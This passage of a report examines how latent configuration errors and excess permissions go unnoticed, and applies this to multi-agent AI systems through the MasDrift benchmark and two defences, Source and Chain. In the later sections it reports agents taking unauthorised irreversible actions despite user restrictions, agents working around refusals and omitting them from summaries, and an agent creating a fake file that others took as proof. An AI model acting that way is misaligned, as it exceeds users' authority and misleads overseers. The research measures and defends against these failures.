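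Records that Xu and colleagues studied from a large, unnamed US storage company suggest that latent errors are also more serious than other configuration errors. They made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75.0% of the high-severity ones. Their mean diagnosis time was 31% longer than that of errors that appeared at startup, and their median was about four times as long. Latent errors may be more serious partly because they tend to affect emergency features, which customers need most when something else has already gone wrong.

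### Running the later code early

Xu and colleagues built PCheck, a tool that tests late-running code at startup. Developers first describe how their program loads its settings, usually in fewer than ten lines. PCheck then follows each setting's value through the source code and copies the instructions that use it. When those instructions depend on other variables, PCheck works backwards to find their values. If it can't determine a value before the system runs, it leaves out the instruction that needs the value and the ones after it.

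The copied code must not change anything outside the check, so PCheck replaces risky operations with harmless tests. When MySQL opens a new error log, for instance, the normal code also closes the old one. PCheck's version only tests whether MySQL could open the file. The system runs these checks at the end of startup and can repeat them periodically in case a file disappears later. An exception, an error code or an abnormal exit counts as evidence of a bad setting.

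PCheck caught 44 of the 58 latent errors it was tested on, or 76%. The researchers found 37 of the 58 through their own search and took the other 21 from past failures. PCheck caught all 20 errors in which the value had the wrong type or format or was not a permitted option, 14 of the 19 bad file paths, and 10 of the 19 remaining errors.

PCheck also reported 282 errors, with three false alarms, in 830 configuration files that users had posted online. But 188 of the 282 depended on the machine that ran the test. For example, a file path might have existed on the user's computer but not on the researchers' machine. So PCheck can detect a mismatch between a setting and its environment, but users hadn't necessarily made 282 mistakes.

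PCheck depends on the later code failing in a recognisable way, so it can't detect what Xu and colleagues call "legal misconfigurations", whose values are valid but produce behaviour nobody intended. If a setting only chooses between two branches and both run normally, PCheck doesn't generate a check for it. Partly for this reason, PCheck generated checks for only 32 of MySQL's 462 settings.

This limit matters a great deal for permissions because a setting that decides whose credential a worker uses selects between branches that both work. Running the later code early would produce a successful call even if the setting were wrong.

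The second prediction applies only partly to agent systems. The programming habit behind latent errors is present in them. Xu and colleagues note that Java and Python programs often fetch settings on demand through standard libraries, without a systematic check at startup, and developers write much agent software in Python. Anthropic's platform similarly does not test a stored credential before a session runs. But in the six systems, latent errors were exposed when the rare path ran, because something then broke. An agent with excess permission can take the rare path and succeed, in which case the fault stays hidden after it has begun to do harm.

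The published AI cases are also mixed. The compiler bug that affected Claude had no visible effect for at least eight months, which fits the second prediction. Some Sonnet 4 requests, by contrast, were misrouted from the first day, but too few for anyone to notice.

### Latent errors and latent conditions

"Latent" has a broader meaning in the study of accidents. James Reason, a British psychologist who analysed disasters in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or control-room operator, and it usually has an immediate effect. A latent condition results from an earlier decision by a designer, builder, manager or procedure writer. It can remain dormant for years until it combines with an active failure and local circumstances to breach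 the defences against an accident.

Reason used the term "latent errors" in *Human Error* (1990) but later preferred "latent conditions", because a reasonable decision can also create a weakness. The licence that Tymshare's staff gave Hardy's compiler fits this description. It served a sensible purpose and caused harm only when a user happened to name the billing file.

"Latent" has a narrower meaning in software research than in Reason's work. A latent configuration error is a wrong value in a particular place, and an engineer who finds it can correct it. Reason's latent conditions include understaffing, unworkable procedures and alarms that people have learned to distrust. No program could find these by reading a configuration file. Anthropic's reviewers may have been working under such a condition when they dismissed accurate warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

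The payments system in the running example has both a latent error and a latent condition. The changed cache setting is a latent error in the software sense, at least until a call triggers it. The latent condition is an earlier decision to give the payments worker's credential all of the reader's permissions. That decision was convenient and did no harm while each worker used its own credential, but it also hides the cache fault. If the payments credential had excluded the reader's ordinary lookups, the service would have refused the first one that carried the wrong key, probably within half an hour of the change. Correcting the cache setting would end the current fault, but the broad credential could still hide later ones.

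### Failures between systems that each work

Google's User-ID system suffered an outage even though each component worked by its own rules. A monitor that was no longer registered reported zero resource usage. The capacity allocation system treated this as the expected load and reduced the User-ID system's quota, which disrupted services including YouTube and Gmail.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a cross-system interaction failure. Each system behaves correctly by its own specification, but the two disagree about what passes between them. The study examined 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and attributed 11 of them (20%) to such disagreements. These incidents lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. They don't show how long a silent fault would last, because they were major outages that the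 providers publicly reported.

Public reports rarely explain a fault in enough detail to show its mechanism, so Tang and colleagues used the issue trackers of seven open-source data systems that companies often run together. They randomly sampled 360 resolved issues whose title or summary named at least two of the systems, and found 120 interaction failures. Configuration caused 30 of these. In 12, one system incorrectly ignored a setting, and in another six, it overruled a setting that should have applied. Ten involved values that were wrong only in combination with another system, and the last two involved values that broke the connecting code.

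Among the ignored and overruled settings, values repeatedly disappeared when one system translated them for another or merged them with other settings. In one case, the data-processing system Spark ignored the identity and key that an operator had configured for its connection to Hive, a system for querying stored data. This closely parallels a wrong credential in an agent system, because the operator had specified whose authority the connection should use and the connecting software disregarded it.

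Ordinary tests often miss these faults because each team mainly tests its own system. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether components work together, covered any of the outside systems Spark depends on. Tang and colleagues found 15 discrepancies with a fairly simple test that passed data between Spark and Hive in several ways, even though developers had already fixed many similar problems between the two systems.

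Other work also suggests that systems are prone to failure at their boundaries. Yin and colleagues found that 21.7% to 57.3% of misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, sometimes on a different machine. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) observe that cloud engineers are dividing their software into smaller, simpler parts while the interactions between them become more complex and diverse. A multi-agent system takes this further, since each worker may have a narrow job and a short list of tools but depend on an orchestrator, a credential store and several outside services.

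There are reasons to be cautious about the third prediction. The other 44 incidents in the public reports were not interaction failures, so boundary faults were a minority even among major outages. The issue-tracker sample can't show how common boundary faults are, because the researchers looked for issues that named more than one system. A company that runs all its agents on one vendor's platform may also have fewer mismatches than one that connects separately built systems, because a single team can keep the platform's parts consistent.

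The known AI cases tend to support the prediction but don't settle it. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner put test machines on the internet, and a switch intended for internal traffic also affected contractor platforms. But Asana's bug was in the company's own server and may not have involved a mismatch with another component. The studies give engineers good reason to check handoffs and credential lookups first, but not to rule out the components themselves.

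### What error messages reveal

The fourth prediction has the weakest numerical support. Most of the 120 interaction failures that Tang and colleagues studied were easy to notice, because 89 of them caused a crash, a hang or a failed job. The researchers also did not consider these failures especially hard to diagnose compared with failures that produce no visible symptom.

A crash does not necessarily identify the setting at fault, though. Liu and colleagues describe a user whose Nginx server needed a newer security library, but the only message was "The connection was reset", which could have had many other causes. Another user received a syntax error from Apache when the real problem was an incompatible version of a component. Spark also reported success for jobs that had failed on YARN, the system running them.

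Liu and colleagues count 112 cases of semantic misinterpretation, or 43% of that category, in which the software departed from what the user expected without an obvious symptom such as a crash. They also give 112 as the number of cases in the whole collection with too little information for troubleshooting, and two of their examples come from a different category, so it is unclear what the figure covers. If it covers the whole collection, users had adequate information in about 85% of cases, which counts against the prediction.

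However, both collections contain only problems that somebody noticed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to report a crash than a silent failure, and they excluded issues that developers had rated as minor. Liu and colleagues included only questions with an accepted answer, so a user had noticed, described and resolved every problem in their collection. The true share of silent faults is therefore probably higher than either collection suggests, but neither study provides a way to estimate how much higher.

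Of the 39 interaction failures that involved configuration or monitoring, 15 (38%) did not show up as a crash, a hang or a failed job, compared with 16 of the 81 (20%) that involved handling data or controlling work. The higher figure is more relevant here because permissions are a matter of configuration, but both groups are small and subject to the same reporting bias.

For agents, the strongest argument for the fourth prediction is how permission checks work, and the older counts add little. A service normally logs an error when it refuses a call, but it has no error to log when the credential is valid and it has no information about which worker should be using it. A service that also received the worker's identity could detect and report a mismatch, so the prediction applies to common designs and could be false for better ones.

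### The payments example

The running example shows what each prediction would mean for an engineer investigating the fault, but it can't confirm the predictions because its details are invented.

The faulty setting, "File credentials by workflow", is a legal option and would be sensible in a system whose workers all shared the same access. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know that these workers have different credentials. PCheck would miss it because the code that uses the setting looks up a credential and finds one, so it produces no exception or error code.

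The second prediction fits less well. Squid did not use its faulty path until it rotated the logs, but the payments system uses its cache setting from the first lookup. Only calls with the harmful combination are rare, and with four of them a day, latency could explain a delay of several hours. If the fault lasts for a week, nearly all of that time comes after the harm has begun.

The third prediction depends on what the cache's developers promised. If they promised only to return whatever credential is stored under a given label, then the cache, the reader that uses the credential it receives, and the service that accepts a valid key all work correctly. The fault is in how they interact, and each team could test its own component without finding it. But if the developers promised to keep the workers' credentials apart, the changed setting breaks that promise, and the fault is an ordinary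 misconfiguration of one component. Writing down who must keep credentials separate would give at least one team a requirement to test.

As for the fourth prediction, the service returns success for all 100 misdirected calls a day, so there is no error message to identify the setting. If the cache had made the opposite mistake and given the payments worker the reader's credential, the service would have refused the first payment, and someone would have started looking for the cause. Liu and colleagues found 70 roughly similar cases, in which a firewall, a file permission or another security control stopped software from reaching something it needed.

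## Why does excess access raise no complaint, and how does it build up?

An employee who can't open a folder she needs will ask someone to fix it, but a colleague who was given access to the same folder by mistake has nothing to report. He may never try to open it, and if he does, it opens. The same is true of programs, including worker agents.

Wrongful refusals and excessive grants could arise equally often, and excessive grants would still be more numerous at any given time if they took longer to correct. The average number of errors present at any moment equals the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long each one lasts on average. Suppose a company's administrators wrongly refuse access once a month and wrongly grant it once a month. If they correct each refusal after an hour and each excessive grant after a year, the company will have about 12 excessive grants at any time and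 hardly ever a wrongful refusal.

### How quickly people fix a refusal

*Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) studies Grey, an experimental system that lets people unlock office doors with their phones. Someone with authority over a door can pass that authority on by phone, so the logs show both the refusals and the rule changes that fixed them. The logs cover 10,911 attempts by 29 people to open 25 doors. On 212 occasions, somebody had to change the rules before a person could get in. The wait exceeded ten minutes in 39 of these cases and an hour in 21, so people fixed more than four-fifths of these refusals within ten minutes.

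Someone outside a locked door knows what is wrong and often whom to call, which favours quick repair. The 212 cases also leave out anyone who gave up. Even so, ten minutes is very short compared with the weeks and months that the known AI faults lasted.

The researchers tried to prevent such waits with a program that looked for patterns in past use to predict who would need access. For example, if most people who had entered a certain office had also entered the lab, it suggested lab access for an office user who had never entered the lab. It sent the suggestion to someone who had granted similar access before, and it dropped patterns that kept producing bad suggestions. In a simulation based on the logs, the program predicted 58% of the access that people were willing to allow but had not yet set up, and it reduced the number of repairs at the door by 43%.

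The program can only recommend more access. Bauer and colleagues defined the intended rules to include everything the system already allowed, so no existing permission could count as a mistake. If somebody used an excessive permission, the log would record an ordinary successful entry, and the program might treat it as a sign that similar people needed access too. A follow-up study, *Discovering Access-Control Misconfigurations* (Bauer, Liang and colleagues, 2012), again looked for access that the rules wrongly forbade. That is a reasonable aim for usability research, but it means neither study could show how long excess access lasts.

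### Fixes that grant too much

A complaint about denied access draws an administrator's attention to the rules, but the complaints stop once the person can get in, even if the fix also lets in many others. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) examined 486 real cases in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* and found that administrators often resorted to trial and error, largely because the software gave them too little information about why it had refused a request.

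*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) found that 38.1% of the fixes it studied granted too much access. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they couldn't solve themselves, so the share may be lower for routine repairs. At the reported rate, a company resolving ten refusals a month would add about 46 excessive grants a year. The Internet Society also reports that authentication and access control was the most common challenge in a sample of forum posts about configuring cloud services.

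Shen and colleagues describe a user who could not download a file from a server running Vsftpd, a file-transfer program. The log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened the server to more people. The cause was a single setting that blocks files whose names match a pattern.

To find out whether better messages would help, the researchers built a tool that shows developers where their programs refuse access but don't record who was refused, what they tried to do and to which file or table. They gave 32 administrators six real access problems. The administrators made 27 fixes that granted too much access with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also cut diagnosis time by 64.2% on average. They evidently didn't want to grant broad access but did so when they couldn't find the narrow fix.

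### What audits have found

If refusals are short-lived and excessive grants are not, an audit of a working system should find far more excessive grants than refusals. The best test of this is *Baaz* (Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg), which describes a tool that looks for permissions inconsistent with those of a person's peers. The tool needs no written policy, which is useful because the organisations it examined had none available.

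Baaz first groups the files that exactly the same people can open. It then compares each group of people with a second list, such as the members of a department or a mailing list. If everyone in human resources can read a folder, along with one person from facilities, Baaz reports that person as a possible error. It also looks for near-matches within the permissions themselves. If ten people can open a set of 100 files and an eleventh can open only 99, it reports that the eleventh may be missing access to one. An administrator decides whether each report is a real error, a false alarm or an intended exception.

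The researchers ran Baaz on a file server in their own organisation that held confidential documents, and tested it once each on two other sets of permissions. Administrators and owners confirmed these errors:

| What Baaz checked | Users | Items | Cases of excess access | Cases of missing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 119 | 105,682 directories | 10 | 8 |
| Internal web pages | 1,794 | 1,917 pages and similar items | 3 | 4 |
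| Email lists | 115 | 243 lists | 6 | 6 |

The totals are 19 cases of excess access and 18 of missing access. This split is far more even than the one in the invented example, and it counts against a simple version of the argument.

One explanation is that nobody had tried to use the missing access. Das and colleagues note that some of the people affected had recently joined or changed jobs and had not yet opened anything. A person left off an email list gets no refusal, because the messages don't arrive. Wrongly denied access can therefore go unnoticed too, until somebody tries to use it.

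The method may also undercount excess access. Baaz looks for small differences between people and treats large ones as deliberate, so it would probably miss a folder that everyone could open by mistake. The counts also don't show how many directories each error affected. On the file server, the ten cases of excess access gave seven people access to 1,639 directories they should not have been able to read, while the eight cases of missing access affected 163. A two-day manual check of 276 directories found five more errors, four of them excess access.

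The administrators had not known about these errors, and they promptly fixed the excess access on the file server once they saw the report. One of them said, "I didn't even know these folks had access!" This supports the claim that excess access goes unnoticed, even though the counts don't show that it is more common.

### Routing errors that disturbed nobody

Internet routing has the same asymmetry on a much larger scale. The Internet's separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. An operator may announce a route by mistake, and traffic often still arrives.

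In *Understanding BGP Misconfiguration*, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2002) collected route announcements from 23 vantage points for three weeks from late December 2001. They emailed operators to ask whether new routes that disappeared within a day had been mistakes, and tested whether they could still reach the addresses. Errors affected 200 to 1,200 address blocks a day, or 0.2% to 1.0% of those in the global routing table. About three-quarters of the new announcements on a typical day were mistakes.

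Only 4% of the misconfigured blocks lost connectivity. The share was 13% when counted by incident, because the largest incidents were mostly harmless. Some operators could detect connectivity problems only through customers' complaints.

Operators corrected the disruptive errors sooner. About 20% of all misconfigurations lasted more than an hour, compared with 5% of those that disrupted connectivity. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that operators noticed the disruptive ones earlier and gave them priority. The study can't show how long an error that disrupts nothing might last, because it counted only routes that disappeared within a day, and a mistake that went unnoticed for a month would have looked like a deliberate change.

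Most of the harmless errors were of a kind that doesn't misdirect traffic. In 77% of confirmed cases, counted by address block, a network had announced its own addresses in smaller pieces, which only adds clutter. When an unrelated network announced the addresses, 44% of incidents disrupted connectivity. Excess access more closely resembles a route leak, in which a network passes on a route it should have withheld and ends up carrying traffic against its own policy. Leaks did not break connections directly, although some operators noticed congestion and a few had outages.

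In some instances, a safeguard hid the error. An internet provider's filters discarded a customer's incorrect announcements without warning the customer. The researchers could see the mistake only when the provider removed the filters to investigate something else.

### How access widens over time

An organisation can end up with a lot of excess access without anyone deciding to grant it, because its permissions change in small steps, most of which make sense at the time.

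Many excess permissions begin as manual fixes. Companies often describe their cloud setup in files, from which a program builds the running system, a practice called infrastructure-as-code. An engineer who adds a permission by hand during an outage changes the running system but not the file. The mismatch lasts until someone compares the two or applies the file again. Applying the file removes the extra permission, and if that breaks something, the engineer soon finds out and restores the permission. The engineer may also copy the broad permission into the file so that it survives the next update. A comparison then finds nothing wrong because the file and the running system match.

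Router operators have had the opposite problem. Some operators who replied to Mahajan and colleagues had corrected a running router but forgotten to save the change, which takes a separate command. When the router restarted, it loaded the old configuration and began announcing old routes. Outdated configurations caused 36 of the confirmed incidents, and 20 of these disrupted connectivity.

Excess access also builds up through temporary grants. Das and colleagues observe that employees often receive access to shared files for a short collaboration and that administrators rarely revoke it afterwards, though they give no figure. They also describe people who change jobs and keep their old access for a while to help with the transition. No event marks the day when this intended exception becomes an error.

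Changing a default can leave older permissions untouched. In the organisation that used Baaz, an administrator applied a new policy only to employees who joined after it was announced, so some longer-serving staff kept wider access than newer colleagues. Someone who checked only recent accounts would have had reason to think the policy was working.

Roles also widen when people reuse them. Suppose another team at the payments company needs a worker to correct supplier records. The team gives the new worker the reader's role, then adds edit permission to that role. The reader can now edit as well, although nobody changed the reader itself. People accumulate access in a similar way when they change jobs within a company, and these changes caused most of the excess access that Baaz found. Das and colleagues cite a report of about 1,000 organisational changes within a few months in one business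 group of 3,000 people.

Finally, a credential can outlive its task. Shutting down a worker does not necessarily cancel its key, and any program that kept a copy can go on using it until the key expires or somebody revokes it. Developers have a reason to choose long lifetimes, because a key that expires before the task is done stops the work and brings a complaint, while leaving a key valid for longer than needed causes no immediate problem.

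The same incentive discourages cleaning up. Administrators who remove a permission that someone needs will hear about it within hours, but nobody thanks them for removing an unused one. Some organisations also knowingly choose broad access. EDUCAUSE's *End User Admin Rights in Higher Ed* (2022) reports that many universities still gave every employee administrator rights, a result similar to that of a survey five years earlier. This was policy rather than drift, but it shows that excess access can persist even when everyone knows about it.

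### How much drift there is

Few studies have measured how long drift lasts, and none of the studies described here did. Most of the available figures give the size of the gap at one moment.

One check compares a declared setup with the running one. Internet registries record which network is supposed to announce each block of addresses. Mahajan and colleagues checked those records against a snapshot of actual routes from September 2001. Among registered blocks that only one network announced, that network differed from the registered one in 31% of cases. Many of these routes were probably correct and the records out of date. A mismatch therefore shows that something has changed, but someone still has to work out whether the declared setup or the running one is wrong.

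Das and colleagues cite a report on four large financial organisations, in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than their roles entitled them to. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* reports that 96% of human users' access goes unused. Oso sells software for managing permissions, and some unused access is intentional because it exists for emergencies. Still, unused access is the easiest kind to remove without complaint, so a share near 96% would suggest that companies seldom try.

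*Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues) presents P-DIFF, a tool that tracks changes in access control over time. It infers the rules from access logs rather than from the permission settings. In a large system, the web server, application, database and file system may each have their own settings, and the outcome of a request reflects all of them.

P-DIFF uses records of who made each request, what they tried to do, and whether the system allowed it. It arranges the requests in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this file in the private folder?" An ordinary decision tree assumes that requests with the same answers always have the same outcome, which stops being true when somebody changes a rule. P-DIFF keeps a timeline of outcomes at the end of each branch and chooses questions that leave as few unexplained switches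 between "allowed" and "refused" as possible. When a new request has an unexpected outcome, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to confirm whether the change was intended. After a break-in, investigators can use the timeline to find the change that first allowed it.

P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 rule changes in logs from Wikipedia, a company firewall and three academic websites, with 12 false alarms. Only Wikipedia had a record of its real changes, and P-DIFF found all 25 of those. For the other four systems, the researchers generated random changes and rewrote the logged outcomes to match, so these results are weaker evidence about the mistakes administrators actually make. Wikipedia's 25 changes took place over 4.2 days, or about six a day. They weren't necessarily errors, but they show how often administrators of a large system have an opportunity to make one.

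P-DIFF mainly missed changes to files and addresses that few people used. It has even less evidence when nobody uses a new permission, because the log then contains no request that would reveal it. In the payments example, P-DIFF would also detect no change if the service's log identifies callers by their credentials, because the log would list the reader's misdirected calls under the payments worker, which is allowed to make them.

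Xiang and colleagues' only evidence for the length of the delay is a report that US companies take 206 days on average to detect a data breach. This is a poor estimate of how long drift lasts, because an access error may be much older than the breach it makes possible, and many breaches have other causes.

### When excess access gets noticed

People do notice excess access when its use takes something away from them. Connectivity suffered in all 54 confirmed incidents in which one network hijacked another's addresses by mistake. In an earlier case, the network AS7007 accidentally announced routes to most of the Internet and disrupted connections for over two hours. Codex users also noticed when their files were deleted.

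Unwanted reading of data may go unnoticed unless the data appears somewhere it shouldn't. Xiang and colleagues list eight publicly reported leaks from 2017 to 2019 that they attribute to access misconfigurations, including one of 198 million US voter records. People noticed these errors only after the data was exposed.

Damage is therefore an unreliable way to detect excess access. In the payments example, the reader might open a supplier's bank details many times without consequence and then one day overwrite an address that somebody needs. The company would probably discover the fault that afternoon but might assume it was recent.

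### What this predicts for agents

When a worker agent lacks a permission its task requires, engineers will probably find and fix the error quickly, usually within hours if the task is common. An unneeded permission will probably remain until someone audits the permissions or it causes visible damage. Excess access is therefore likely to accumulate, and to do so fastest in systems where engineers often have to fix refusals under pressure.

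The Baaz results suggest that missing permissions will also persist wherever no worker has yet needed them, so an audit that only counts errors may find similar numbers of missing and excess permissions. The difference should be clearest among permissions that workers use every day, where missing access should be rare and nearly all remaining errors should be excess access.

Companies could test this by recording when each wrongful refusal or excessive grant began and when somebody fixed it. The published AI cases aren't enough to test it, because faults that were fixed quickly are probably underrepresented among them.

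The prediction also assumes that a refusal reaches someone who can act on it. A person locked out of an office calls for help, but an agent that is refused access may not report the failure. It may instead look for another tool that works, or finish what it can and leave the refusal out of its summary. Missing access could then go unreported too, and the agent's workaround might use a permission that nobody meant it to have.

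## What do language-model agents add to the problem?

A language-model orchestrator writes a new message for each handoff, so it may include a restriction in one message and omit it from the next. An ordinary program passes on settings in a fixed format, and if it drops one, it usually drops the same one every time. Agents may also work around an obstacle that would stop an ordinary program with an error, and then describe the result confidently. Someone who investigates later may find the workflow or the user in the log, but not the worker that acted.

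### Restrictions written in prose

A bank can store the rule "no payment without approval" as a field that its software checks before releasing money. In many agent systems, such a rule is only a sentence in a message. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* gives a coding example in which an agent summarises its task and changes "do not delete outside auth", where auth is a folder, to "clean up irrelevant files". The new instruction is sensible, but it permits deletions that the original forbade.

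The receiving agent can add errors by guessing at missing information. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately but doesn't mention where the contractor is based. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to submit a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent would see the empty field and ask. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend fixed forms for handoffs. They cite a study in which miscoordination between agents caused roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

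A form helps only if software enforces it. In the MasDrift experiment, every supervisor had instructions to include a heading for the user's authorization boundary in each message to a worker, but nothing checked the messages. Some supervisors handed over a task with an empty message.

### How MasDrift measures lost restrictions

The vendor-payments request comes from MasDrift, a set of 600 test tasks. Xu and colleagues (a different group from the one that built PCheck) created it to measure how often a team of agents exceeds a user's authority when nobody attacks the team. Each task asks for preparatory work in a field such as finance, law or healthcare, and reserves about three actions for the user's later approval. The agents can see the tools for both the preparatory work and the reserved actions. For example, an agent that has to draft a referral letter also has the tool that faxes it.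 Nearly all the reserved actions (99%) are irreversible.

The researchers ran the tasks under nine coordination conditions. In one, a single agent did everything. Four used teams of two, four or eight equal peers that handed work to one another, including a specialised version of the four-peer team. The other four used trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors, who split the task for workers at the bottom to carry out. These included a specialised version of the two-level tree.

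Five of the six model configurations used the same model for every agent: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth put the strong Sol model in charge of weaker Nano workers.

Fixed rules determined whether a run completed all the required steps and whether it carried out a reserved action. A separate language model judged whether sensitive information reached anyone outside its permitted audience, and whether the restriction was weakened or missing when the task reached the agent that acted. On a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels for lost restrictions matched theirs in 91% of cases, but it missed one in six of the real losses.

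These are the averages for the five configurations that used one model throughout:

| Structure | Agents | Runs with an unauthorised action | Runs that completed all required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peers | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Specialised peers | 4 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Tree, one level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
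| Tree, two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Specialised tree, two levels | 7 | 12.6% | 97.9% |
| Tree, three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level of supervisors added half a percentage point to the completion rate and eight points to the rate of unauthorised actions. A company that measured only completed work would prefer the deepest tree. But with DeepSeek, teams of eight peers disclosed sensitive information more often than the three-level tree did, in 18.0% of runs compared with 10.3%.

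### Why the trees did worse

In a tree of agents, the supervisor rewrites the request before any worker sees it. In one run, a doctor wanted a consultation note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring physician. In a message of about 1,700 characters, the supervisor told the team to mark the note for signature but never told them not to send it. Three workers each sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system.

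Xu and colleagues located 3,950 lost restrictions, 88% of which disappeared at the first handoff. In three-level trees, the share was still 72%. Extra levels therefore did little to increase losses, but according to Xu and colleagues, those levels increased the number of workers who could act after a loss. Peers lost restrictions too, but in at least 94% of those cases no agent then took a reserved action.

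This explanation covers only some of the results. In three-level trees of Gemini agents, 23.0% of runs included an unauthorised action, but the judge found a lost restriction in only 1.0%. Most of those agents apparently had the restriction and acted anyway, which is disobedience or misreading rather than privilege misrouting. The judge's errors are too few to explain a gap this large. The 19.8% figure therefore measures how often deep trees exceeded the user's authority for any reason, so it overstates how often a handoff caused the problem.

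The instructions may have contributed. Workers in the trees were told to complete their part "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, and supervisors were told to check for unfinished work before answering. Peers had no comparable instruction to finish. The deeper trees also had more agents, handoffs and tool calls, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these from the effect of depth. But the number of calls alone doesn't explain the difference, because with DeepSeek about 1.2% of tool calls in three-level trees were unauthorised, compared with 0.2% among eight peers.

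Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper describes 600 tasks for every model, but the percentages and token counts for Sol fit 200 tasks per condition. For Qwen, the percentages imply about 55 lost restrictions, while the breakdown by handoff shows 733. Without Qwen, the share lost at the first handoff is still about 87%, so that finding doesn't depend on the Qwen discrepancy.

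All the tasks were synthetic and in English, with no coding or open web use. Each task ran once per condition, so the results don't show how often a team that kept a restriction on one attempt would lose it on the next.

### A lost restriction as a latent error

With one level of supervision, all-Sol teams lost the user's restriction in 63.5% of runs but took no unauthorised action in any run. A test that measured only actions would therefore have found no failures. Xu and colleagues call a run a near miss when the restriction is lost but no unauthorised action follows. The error is latent, because the restriction is already gone and harm depends only on whether a worker later uses the reserved tool.

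Pairing a lead that drops restrictions with workers that act on whatever they receive can expose the error, as the sixth configuration shows. Across the four kinds of tree, teams with a Sol lead and Nano workers took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of runs, compared with 1.0% for teams using only Sol and 9.4% for teams using only Nano, the weaker model. In the single-model teams, Nano leads rarely lost the restriction, while Sol leads lost it often but had cautious Sol workers below them.

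Companies can save money by having a strong model plan while cheaper ones do most of the work. Suppose the payments company's orchestrator often shortens "prepare the batch and wait for approval" to "complete the batch". Nobody notices, because its payments worker habitually asks before releasing money. Months later, the company switches the worker to a cheaper model, which pays the first batch without asking. Engineers would naturally suspect the new model, although the orchestrator had been leaving out the restriction all along.

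Each faulty message disappears when its run ends, but the combination of lead model and instructions that produced it remains and keeps producing others like it. This latent error differs somewhat from a wrong path in a configuration file, because an engineer who inspects the configuration will not see that the messages are missing a sentence.

### Two defences and their costs

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of preserving the user's restrictions. In both, a separate model first reads the original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule specifies what the agents may use the tool on, and whether they may use it immediately, only after approval, or never. For the vendor payments, the agents may draft the batch immediately but need approval to issue a payment.

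When an agent tries to use a tool, software gives the call two scores. The first is 0 if the call fits the permitted scope, 1 if the fit is uncertain and 2 if the call falls outside it. The second is 0 if the call may run now, 1 if it may run only after approval and 2 if it may never run. The software then acts on the higher score. It allows the call at 0, asks the user to confirm at 1 and refuses the call at 2.

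The Source defence keeps the rules written from the user's request outside the team of agents, and software checks every call against them. A restriction therefore still applies even if a supervisor omits it. In the Chain defence, the rules travel with the task, and a model narrows them at each handoff to fit the next agent's job. Ordinary code prevents the model from widening the rules, so Chain enforces attenuation.

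The table gives results for all eight multi-agent structures together. Changes in completion are in percentage points.

| Models | Unauthorised actions, no defence | With Source | With Chain | Change in completion, Source | Change in completion, Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
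| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol lead, Nano workers | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain nearly eliminated unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required. A supervisor can't foresee everything a worker will need, and the model that narrows the rules doesn't receive the user's original request, so restrictions accumulate until the workers can't do their jobs. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. It also needed less extra computation, increasing the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 7% to 19%, compared with 16% to 42% for Chain.

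Source's remaining unauthorised actions come mostly from the design of the test, which had no live user, so the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers rescored the runs as if the user had refused every request, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by another 5.8 points for Sol and by about one point or less for the other configurations. A real user would refuse some requests and approve others, so the results should fall between the two, unless the user approves everything out of habit. The rescoring couldn't show what agents would do after a refusal, such as trying a different tool.

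Chain's mistakes would be easier to notice, since a blocked worker can't finish and somebody may complain. Source can wrongly block a call or wrongly allow one. Neither defence would reliably catch the wrong credential in the running example, because the rules apply to tools, not to individual workers. If the request allows a tool, the check passes regardless of which worker uses it or which key the call carries.

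### Agents that work around obstacles

In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. According to Reid and colleagues, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, where an ordinary file search would have returned an error, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

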